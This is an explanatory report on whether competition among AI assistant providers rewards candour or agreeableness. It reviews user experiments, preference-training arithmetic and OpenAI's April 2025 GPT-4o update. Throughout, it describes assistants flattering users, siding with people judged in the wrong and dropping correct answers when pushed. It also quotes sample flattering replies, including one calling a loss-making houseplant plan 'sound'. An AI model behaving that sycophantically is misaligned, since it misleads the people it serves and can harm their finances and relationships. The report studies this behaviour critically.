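# Does competition among AI assistant providers reward candour or agreeableness?

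## What would it mean for a market to reward candour?

Providers of AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), compete for users and money, and they advertise their assistants as honest. But people also ask assistants questions to which an honest answer is unwelcome, such as whether a manuscript is any good, who was in the wrong in a quarrel, or whether to put their savings into a business. A user might go back to the assistant that caught a mistake, or to the one that was nicer.

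Candour means telling users what the evidence supports, even when they would rather not hear it. A market rewards candour if a provider has more users or revenue with a candid assistant than it would have with a less candid one.

### Four answers to one business plan

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a monthly houseplant box. Customers would pay $30. The plants and packaging cost $21 and postage costs $12, so the business loses $3 on every box, and the better it sells the more it loses. The user mentions that she means to leave her job in the spring. Here are four possible answers:

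| | Candid | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "You know your customers, and the care cards are a lovely touch. The numbers don't work yet, though: a box costs $33 and sells for $30. Please keep the job until that changes." | "What a wonderful idea! Your love of plants comes through on every page, and people will feel it. Go for it!" |
| **Cold** | "Each box loses $3. Growth increases the loss. Do not resign on the strength of this plan." | "The plan is sound. The price suits the market. Proceed to launch." |

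Warmth is friendliness of tone, and it differs between the rows. Agreeableness means fitting the content of an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear. People easily confuse the two because flattery usually comes in a friendly tone. The cold and agreeable answer breaks that pattern and is perhaps the most dangerous of the four, since it reads like an expert's assessment and a user wary of flattery might well trust it.

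Researchers call agreement, praise or validation sycophancy when the facts do not warrant it. Aaron Fanous and colleagues define it as a tendency to "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement", as summarised in Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. Both agreeable answers fit. But if postage cost $4 instead of $12, each box would earn $5, and "the plan is sound" would be candid. So nobody can identify sycophancy from the wording alone. Harsh answers must be judged against the facts too, since an assistant that harshly criticised the profitable version of the plan would be no more candid than one that praised the loss-making version.

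Providers describe sycophancy more loosely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a sycophantic model as "overly flattering or agreeable", which covers both tone and content. A company could therefore make its model's tone less flattering, leave its judgements unchanged, and sincerely believe it had reduced sycophancy.

### Who sells assistants, and who pays

About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 1 billion use Gemini each month, by the companies' own counts in International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Claude has only an outside estimate, of about 245 million monthly users in May. Web visits allow a more even comparison. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing firm Momentic based on Similarweb's traffic estimates, gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October's visits to seven large assistants, Gemini 24.7%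 and Claude 11.7%. DeepSeek, xAI's Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot share the rest. The count excludes Meta AI, companion apps such as Character.AI and the main Chinese-language assistants other than DeepSeek. It also excludes app use, which can change the shares substantially. The research firm Graphite combined web and app sessions for six services and estimated a much larger share for ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

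The companies rank differently by revenue than by number of users. OpenAI took in US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about US$17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two have historically calculated revenue in different ways. Even allowing generously for that, competing for users is clearly not the same as competing for revenue, and a provider could lose one contest by being candid and still win the other.

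OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: subscriptions, advertising, business contracts and fees from developers. Each gives a provider a somewhat different reason to care how its assistant answers.

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee. In early 2026, ChatGPT's consumer plans cost $8, $20 or $200 a month, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. The Chinese-language report *OpenAI筹备IPO* (凤凰网, 2026) says that 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, or roughly one in twelve. Since the fee is the same for ten messages or a thousand, and every message uses computing time, the provider has a direct interest in renewals but not in long conversations. The houseplant entrepreneur has an excellent reason to renew if she knows that the assistant saved her from ruin.

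Advertising rewards long and frequent conversations because they create more places to show ads. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in the coming weeks for free users and subscribers on the $8 plan in the United States, while Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). By early December, OpenAI's ads were earning $3 billion a year on an annualized basis, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) puts at around $50 billion a year.

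OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise covers what advertisers can buy, so OpenAI could keep it and still face a less direct pressure, because a company that sells advertising gains when people stay longer, whatever keeps them there. Most campaigns on ChatGPT now also use either payment per click or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales, and a user whom the assistant has talked out of starting a business is less likely to buy an advertiser's cardboard boxes.

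Business contracts seem the most likely source of income to reward candour, because the buyer is often not the user. An employer that buys an assistant for bookkeeping or programming bears the cost of errors and wants to hear about them, even if the employee would prefer a compliment. This income is also large. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) cites company president Greg Brockman as saying that business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter of 2026.

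Finally, developers pay by the amount of text a model processes and build their own products with it. One developer may want a companion that affirms everything, and another may want a contract checker that finds fault with everything. The provider earns money from both, so it benefits from a model that will follow either instruction.

The balance among these sources can shift quickly. Constantin reports that in December 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. That gives more weight to people and firms that pay, but whether it favours candour depends on what they are paying for.

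### Where demand reaches the product

Users' wishes can shape an assistant when providers train it on ratings, when providers decide whether to launch a new version, and when users choose whether to switch to another provider.

Preference training is the first of these. People compare two answers to the same question, or rate one with a thumb up or down, and the provider adjusts the model to produce more of what they favoured. In the usual method, a second model learns to give every answer a score, *s*, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer about the houseplants, the gap in scores is about 0.4. Training then pushes the assistant toward high scores, limited only by a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of the agreeable answer are its original odds multiplied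 by e^(gap ÷ penalty weight). With even odds at the start and a penalty weight of 0.1, they come to about 57 to 1, so the assistant gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time. If 60% of raters preferred candour instead, training would amplify candour by the same amount. OpenAI blamed this stage in part for its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

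Before a launch, providers can run an A/B test, in which they give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups respond. Because assignment is random, any difference beyond chance must come from the versions, and with enough users even tiny differences can be detected. If each group has a million people and about half of them return the next week, chance alone typically moves the gap between the groups by about 0.07 percentage points, so a gain of 0.2 points stands out. Providers can therefore end up choosing a version based on a preference too slight for any user to notice in herself. The test cannot measure anything that happens after it ends, so a two-week test would miss the houseplant business failing the next year. OpenAI's advertising pilot gives some indication of how providers use metrics in launch decisions. OpenAI extended the pilot to more countries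 after finding no effect on its measures of consumer trust and seeing that few users dismissed the ads.

Such tests often compare retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, which directly affects subscription revenue. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200 on a $20 monthly plan. At 92%, she stays for twelve and a half months and pays $250. But retention doesn't show why people return. A user who learns in one message that her business plan loses money may have nothing more to ask about it, while a user who got encouragement comes back for a logo, then for supplier letters, and eventually for help with her debts. Measures of activity have the same weakness. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, reports that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day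 six months after signing up than in their first month. Either growing usefulness or growing attachment would produce that increase.

Only switching requires a competitor. A monopolist could also train on ratings and test for retention, and might end up with a flattering product. Competition adds the threat that users will leave, which is real here but easy to overstate. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in any given week, so many people already use an alternative. ChatGPT's share of web visits also fell from 78% in July 2025 to under 54% in May 2026. But its own traffic stayed within a narrow band throughout, according to Momentic's figures. The share fell mostly because Gemini and Claude grew, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that users left ChatGPT.

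### Choosing an answer and being served by it

Users can punish bad advice by leaving only if they recognise that it is bad. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with much medical or legal advice. Many answers from assistants are credence goods. If the houseplant entrepreneur keeps her job, she never sees the failure she avoided, and if she resigns and the business folds, she may blame the postal service rather than the advice.

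A market can reward what users choose without rewarding what serves them, and both can differ from what users say they want. A user might ask for brutal honesty, give a thumbs-up to praise, and lose her savings by relying on it. Iyer describes experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about their personal conflicts as better and more trustworthy, but became less willing to repair those conflicts. Agreeable answers are not always harmful. Someone who has already signed a lease may be better served, at least at first, by encouragement than by criticism of the decision.

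### Three outcomes, and what would count as evidence

One possible outcome is differentiation on candour, where a provider makes its product noticeably different by telling users what others will not. Evidence for it would be an assistant that gives unwelcome answers more often than its rivals to the same questions, when the facts call for them, and signs that users notice the difference and choose the product because of it. Slogans are not evidence of this, and neither is growth by itself. Claude's web visits rose 24% in October 2026, just after Anthropic released three models in about two weeks, and Momentic cautions that the data cannot tie the visits to any one model, let alone to a trait such as honesty. If users in blind comparisons could not tell the candid assistant from the rest, or if its provider kept losing customers until it softened its answers, that would count heavily against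 this outcome.

Competition could instead produce a race toward agreeableness, in which each provider flatters a little more because the others do. The race would end in an equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its product while the others keep theirs. All of them might prefer a more candid market, but the first to change would lose users. Goedecke, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, predicted something close to this after the GPT-4o episode. When xAI gave Grok flirtatious "companions", he guessed that OpenAI would not let a rival take that market. Evidence of a race would include sycophancy rising after a competitor's flattering release, or a provider that cuts sycophancy, loses users and then reverses the change. Sycophancy falling across the industry while competition intensifies would be hard to reconcile with a race. Finding that every assistant is somewhat sycophantic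 would not prove Goedecke right, since training on ratings could produce that without any rivalry.

The market might instead divide into segments, with providers offering different products to groups of users who want different things. Goedecke argued that OpenAI had already split its audience in 2025, with the chatty GPT-4o for the general public and a model called o3 for professionals, whom flattery would only have hindered. His evidence was thin (he had sent GPT-4o "maybe two messages" that year), and he exempted Google from the pull toward flattery because its users were mainly developers, which is no longer true of an app with a billion users. The idea is still plausible, and OpenAI has also written that "a single default can't capture every preference". But Friar expects a "continuous blurring" between home and work use, and the same person is likely to want criticism at some times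 and comfort at others.

Evidence that the market has separate segments for candour and agreeableness would be products that continue to give different verdicts on the same facts, and users who choose between those products and stay with their choice. Offering several personality settings is weaker evidence, because the settings may differ only in tone, as when the cheerful and blunt ones both report that the houseplant box loses $3.

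## Do users prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and do they notice?

Competition could push providers toward agreeable assistants only if users rewarded agreement. Several research groups have tested whether they do, usually by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees and then asking what they thought of the conversation. People mostly rate the agreeing chatbot higher, but how much higher depends heavily on what the researchers compared it with, and some of the comparisons have little to do with candour.

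### Agreement compared with blame

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models side with people who ask for advice. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious acts. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

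The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points, though it reads like a ratio. The preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the counts. Of the human replies to advice requests that took a clear side, 39.1% affirmed what the person had done or planned to do. For the models, the share ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%. The models therefore sided with the user more than twice as often as people did, a gap of roughly 48 points. If they had been only 49% more likely to do so, their share would have been 58%. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate is zero by design. The models took the poster's side in 51% of those cases. The Decoder also gives the models' lead on advice requests in points, as 38 to 55.

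These shares exclude replies without an explicit verdict, which made up more than half of every model's answers to the advice requests. When the researchers instead measured explicit approval as a share of all replies, two of the 11 models no longer affirmed users more often than humans did, but the other nine still did.

Cheng and colleagues tested what users prefer, which the evidence above does not show. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. In one quarrel, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the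 other experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the live chats, their stated intention to return was about 13% higher, a modest difference of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement also changed how people saw their quarrels. After the live chats, those with the agreeing chatbot judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

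The live-chat experiment is a weak test of whether people prefer agreement to candour, because it compared unconditional approval with unconditional blame. The researchers instructed the alternative chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. They had also deliberately sought out people with ambiguous, low-stakes quarrels, in which a fair-minded friend would have sided with some of the participants. It isn't surprising that people liked approval better. The Reddit quarrels are a fairer test because the unwelcome verdict matched what human readers had concluded, and people still preferred agreement in that test. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that participants often took neutral replies as implicit agreement.

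One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the tone, which makes it possible to fill in all four boxes of the houseplant table. Some participants got a reply in the manner of a close friend and others got one in the manner of a machine. The regression table in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives these differences from the cold, unwelcome reply:

| Reply | Intention to return | Moral trust (belief in the source's integrity) |
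|---|---|---|
| Cold, disagrees | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, disagrees | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Warm, agrees | +0.49 | +0.39 |
| Cold, agrees | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The unwelcome verdict, when delivered warmly, earned as much moral trust as the welcome one. Agreement in a cold tone was rated best, and the houseplant example suggested that this combination might be the most dangerous. Each group had only about 200 people, and in the published version the effect of tone on moral trust remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but its effect on intention to return did not. Still, part of the penalty for candour seems to be a penalty for coldness, which a provider could avoid without changing any verdicts.

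*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reports a similar finding. People discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot, and its agreement raised their trust when it came without flattery, according to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). If so, a provider that wanted to profit from agreement would do best to offer an assistant that agrees with users without flattering them.

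### How much agreement is enough?

Most people use an assistant as the provider ships it, rather than choosing between a flattering version and a critical one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included that default in its comparison of four versions of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default version got no special instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version raised concerns gently, and only after affirming the user. The strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong.

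Before involving any people, Naveed and Fain ran the four versions through standard tests. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct and the default with 59.6%. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%. They therefore seem to have had about the same knowledge but differed in whether they kept to correct answers under pressure.

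Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns below show how each version's ratings differed from those of the accuracy-first version, after statistical adjustment. The validation column comes from a separate test that used requests for social advice.

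| Version | Answers that validated the user | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 50% | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 78% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also rated the accuracy-first version about half a point lower on trust than the default. Its average respect rating was still fairly high, at 3.66 out of 5, but every other version did better, including one that abandoned nearly all of its correct answers when a simulated user pushed back.

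These results don't show that people preferred false answers, because accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answer for the assistant to defend, so no participant benefited from the better version's firmness. That version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, and participants may have marked it down for its manner. This is a serious possibility, since unwelcome verdicts in the imagined quarrels were better received when delivered warmly. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two explanations.

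In another experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but the finished emails were about equally good across all four versions. The emails were easy to write, though, and candid criticism might have helped more with a harder task.

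The comparison between the default and the two sycophantic versions matters most for the idea of a race. From the default to the most sycophantic version, validation rises from 78% to 94% and accuracy under pressure drops sharply, but ratings for respect barely change and those for satisfaction, if anything, fall slightly. None of the differences in ratings among these three versions is statistically significant. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a real gain of perhaps a quarter of a point.

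Conlon and Schwardmann tested the same thing with many more people, whose choice of chatbot could affect which one they used later. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to divide savings between a bank account and a fund, or how much money to send to a stranger. They discussed six or seven of the ten with a chatbot. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on the answer for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, which gave people some reason to answer sincerely.

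Participants rated an ordinary chatbot slightly higher than one instructed to make people feel confident in whatever they were leaning toward. They found the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. All three differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but with some 10,000 conversations in the data, a substantial preference for extra flattery would have shown up. The underlying model had a larger effect, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. At this point, a provider probably gains more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

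Competition makes assistants steadily more sycophantic only if each increase in flattery wins users. If approval rises with flattery up to the present default and then levels off, a provider that flatters more than its rivals gains nothing, while one that flatters much less loses approval. Competition would then push assistants neither toward ever greater sycophancy nor back toward candour.

One would also expect a flat top like this after a race. Providers have trained their models on people's ratings for years, so it would be odd if the defaults were still far below the level of agreement that people rate most highly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have already found that level. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, although the first few models were moderately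 less sycophantic than later ones. An early rise followed by a plateau is consistent with a finished race, but it is equally consistent with each company training on ratings and ignoring the others.

### Choosing after trying several

Few users see two assistants answer the same question, and participants in the experiments discussed so far didn't either. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave participants something closer to a real choice. They had 500 people describe a personal situation, discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants (one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging), and pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the picks, compared with the third expected by chance.

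People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. People therefore seem to have been choosing a conversation partner more than an adviser. Users may do the same when they bring an assistant their personal troubles, but it is less clear that they would choose a bookkeeping assistant this way.

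The other 45.4% chose the neutral or the challenging assistant after only three exchanges with each. A provider might do well by serving this minority, but preference training could still produce an assistant that mostly agrees. Under the training formula and settings used earlier for the houseplant answers, a 54.6% preference for the agreeable answer would make the assistant give it 86% of the time, so most of the people who wanted something else would still get agreement. In practice, the raters also judge answers about code, recipes and history, where a preference for being understood presumably matters less.

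People may also be avoiding opposition more than seeking agreement. Song (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 participants prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or stayed balanced. Average trust was significantly lower for the opposing chatbot (4.56) than for the reinforcing one (5.17) or the balanced one (5.49). Participants trusted the balanced chatbot no less than the one that agreed with them.

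This matters because a candid assistant would have approved of the houseplant plan if the numbers had worked. An experiment with a chatbot that always objects measures how people react to contradiction in general, including contradiction they don't deserve. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version is closer to real candour, since it could agree with a good argument. It still lost approval, so the problem remains, but the more extreme comparisons probably exaggerate it.

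### What people say they want

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale (2026), reported by Naveed and Fain, people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 Americans what kind of support they would want when talking over a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI system. They wanted care and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI, but they wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

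Yet when another 391 people talked to an assistant, the sycophantic version scored higher than a neutral one on the care and validation that people had said they wanted from friends, but no higher on information. When people could choose, they were drawn to the sycophantic version because they felt understood.

Users may say they want a truthful assistant but choose an agreeable one. Economists call the first a stated preference and the second a revealed preference. Trusting the choice over the statement, the usual reaction when the two conflict, seems too quick here, because "truthfulness" in a survey probably makes people think of invented facts and fake citations, which hardly anyone wants. Someone can sincerely want an assistant that never makes things up and also want it to be kind about her quarrel with her sister.

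Another explanation involves no conflict. A person who believes she was right in a quarrel will think an assistant is truthful if it agrees with her and mistaken if it disagrees. She then chooses the agreeable assistant because she values truth. If this is common, the gap between what people say they want and what they choose depends on what they notice, and a market full of people who want candour could still reward agreeableness.

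### Do users notice?

Stanford's article about the experiments by Cheng's group, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, reports that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate. It concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence for this appears thin. In the preprint, only 7% of participants who had the agreeing chatbot and 8% of those who had the disapproving one mentioned objectivity or fairness unprompted when they wrote down their impressions. The researchers call this analysis limited and exploratory. In the live chats, they had also fixed both chatbots' verdicts in advance, so a participant who considered the two equally objective was right.

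People can perceive agreement when asked about it. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and used those ratings to confirm that the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions came across as intended. But it is difficult for people to tell whether the agreement is deserved.

Research on political conversations suggests that people often mistake a chatbot's agreement for impartiality. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss subjects such as gun control with chatbots that agreed with them, disagreed with them or had no special instructions. Participants enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more. They also judged it unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased, although the researchers had deliberately slanted both. A user who relied on that impression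 would leave a candid assistant because she thought it was biased.

In a further experiment, Rathje's team separated factual arguments from validation. Participants' enjoyment came from the validation, while one-sided facts made their opinions more extreme. Providers may therefore be able to keep what users enjoy about sycophancy without misleading them.

Flattery is also hard to spot because it rarely sounds like a compliment. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship, which sounds like a counsellor's assessment. Jurafsky, the experiments' senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

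Being wary of AI doesn't seem to protect users much either. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. The second group trusted the reply less and rated it lower, but an agreeing reply swayed their view of the quarrel just as much.

Some users do notice, and they mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT users discuss sycophancy online, found that about 1.29% of discussions reported a loss of trust. One user, annoyed by the flattery, wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others lost motivation once they realised that their confidence in their work rested on unearned praise. Some defended the validation as easily accessible support. These discussions can't show how common noticing is, because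 people who write about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it. They do show that users can come to distrust an assistant for the same agreement that attracted them, once they notice it.

### Does it help to know?

If the houseplant entrepreneur knows that assistants flatter, she could discount the praise, as an employer discounts a glowing reference. But to discount it correctly, she needs to know how often her assistant praises bad plans. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and an assistant praises every good plan and a share *f* of the bad ones. After hearing praise, the chance that her plan is good is 1 / (1 + *f*), which is 83% if *f* is 0.2 and 56% if *f* is 0.8. If she assumes *f* is 0.2 when it is 0.8, she will be 83% confident in a plan that has a 56% chance of being good.

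Even users who reason perfectly may be misled by a sycophantic chatbot. Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Some still grew more and more confident in something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements didn't prevent this, since it could mislead by choosing which truths to mention. The simulation shows only that this can happen, and doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

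By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of real people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. It also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Yet the chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant already leaned toward. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed about how such a chatbot would affect people's decisions, 82.3% predicted that it would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

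The likely reason is that a slanted adviser can still be informative. While 62% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, 38% did not, and some of those were new to her. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people who are used to some flattery discount it and keep the information. Their results with a more sycophantic chatbot support this. When the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, the convergence almost disappeared, though people still did not end up further apart than without advice. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, which would make sense if people learn to discount flattery with practice, but frequent users may differ in other ways too.

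This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people came away from a flattering chat more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. Part of the explanation is that Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant, while Cheng's group compared one with an assistant that condemned the user. The decisions were also very different. Conlon and Schwardmann included some moral ones, such as how much to give to a stranger, and found no less convergence there. But few people's self-respect depends on how they value a lottery ticket or estimate a tax bill, while it may well depend on whether they wronged a friend.

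The result also suggests that people who return to an agreeable assistant may be getting real help with their decisions, though less than a candid one might give. If so, they have no obvious reason to feel cheated and leave.

### From ratings to actual return

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and the participants were mainly Americans paid to take part online. One session is poor evidence of what subscribers would prefer after a month, when they might have tired of flattery or come to depend on it.

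Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest test, with 1,364 people over three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or dropping a friend. Participants who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start than those who talked to the neutral one, and the difference grew. They also found their assistant more helpful throughout. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, which benefits a company that sells conversations. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who had talked to the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

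The same experiment gives weak evidence about whether users actually return. About 16% of the people with an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions over three weeks, and the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. This may not hold for real users, though, because participants earned a $10 bonus for staying, while real users pay.

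The other experiments measured only whether people intended to return. Participants answered right after a pleasant conversation, before they had acted on the advice. The experiments didn't follow up a year later to find out whether a business had failed or a friend had stopped calling. If users learn to value criticism from such outcomes, short experiments will understate the reward for candour. But a longer experiment wouldn't change much if users never connect the outcome with the advice, as seems likely for a credence good.

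Nobody in these experiments chose between rival products either. Researchers typically gave one model different instructions, which is the right way to isolate the effect of agreement but leaves out most of what people consider when they pick an assistant. Real rivals differ in price, speed and ability, and users with months of conversations stored with one provider have a reason to stay. The much larger effect of the newer model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that a provider with a clearly better model could be quite candid and still attract users. If two models were equally good, a small preference for agreement might determine which one people chose.

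Providers, unlike academics, can use A/B tests to measure whether users actually come back. OpenAI ran such tests before it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the results looked good.

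## What did OpenAI do when user approval and candour conflicted?

The results looked good partly because OpenAI had trained the model to win such comparisons. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question millions of times a day and asked which was better, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). OpenAI used these choices to train the model. People involved in the work told the Journal that staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

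A company can also pay professionals to judge answers. This matters for flattery because a user who asks about a quarrel enjoys reading that they were right, while a hired rater comparing two answers to that user does not.

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices were not appreciably better at science or reasoning in its internal tests. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where anyone can compare answers from two models and pick a favourite. People preferred them for something other than ability, which could have been agreement, clearer writing or a friendlier tone. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept training on those choices because the model was so popular.

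OpenAI's staff could follow GPT-4o's popularity on internal dashboards of daily users. One person who worked on the model described the gain to the Journal as "a 'wow' bump". Staff credited GPT-4o with large rises in daily users in both 2024 and 2025, according to a later Journal article carried by To Vima. Their belief is well documented, but its accuracy is harder to judge. GPT-4o could also work with images and sound, and nobody has published figures that separate the appeal of those features from that of its manner.

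### The version that won the test

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some researchers objected at the time, asking why that would matter. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

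That month, engineers built many candidate versions of the next GPT-4o update. They kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users in an A/B test. Staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users too lavishly. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, and completed the launch on 25 April.

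OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

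The training formula used earlier for the houseplant answers shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose again that the starting odds are even and the penalty weight is 0.1, and that the candid answer scores 0.3 higher than the agreeable one. The model then gives the agreeable answer about 5% of the time. One change that moves the gap by 0.15 toward agreement raises that share to 18%, which testers might overlook, but three such changes together raise it to 82%. These numbers are invented, but whenever training amplifies small differences in score, testing each change separately can miss their combined effect.

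OpenAI also explained why its checks had failed. Results from its standard tests, which use fixed sets of questions, looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a method was available to OpenAI.

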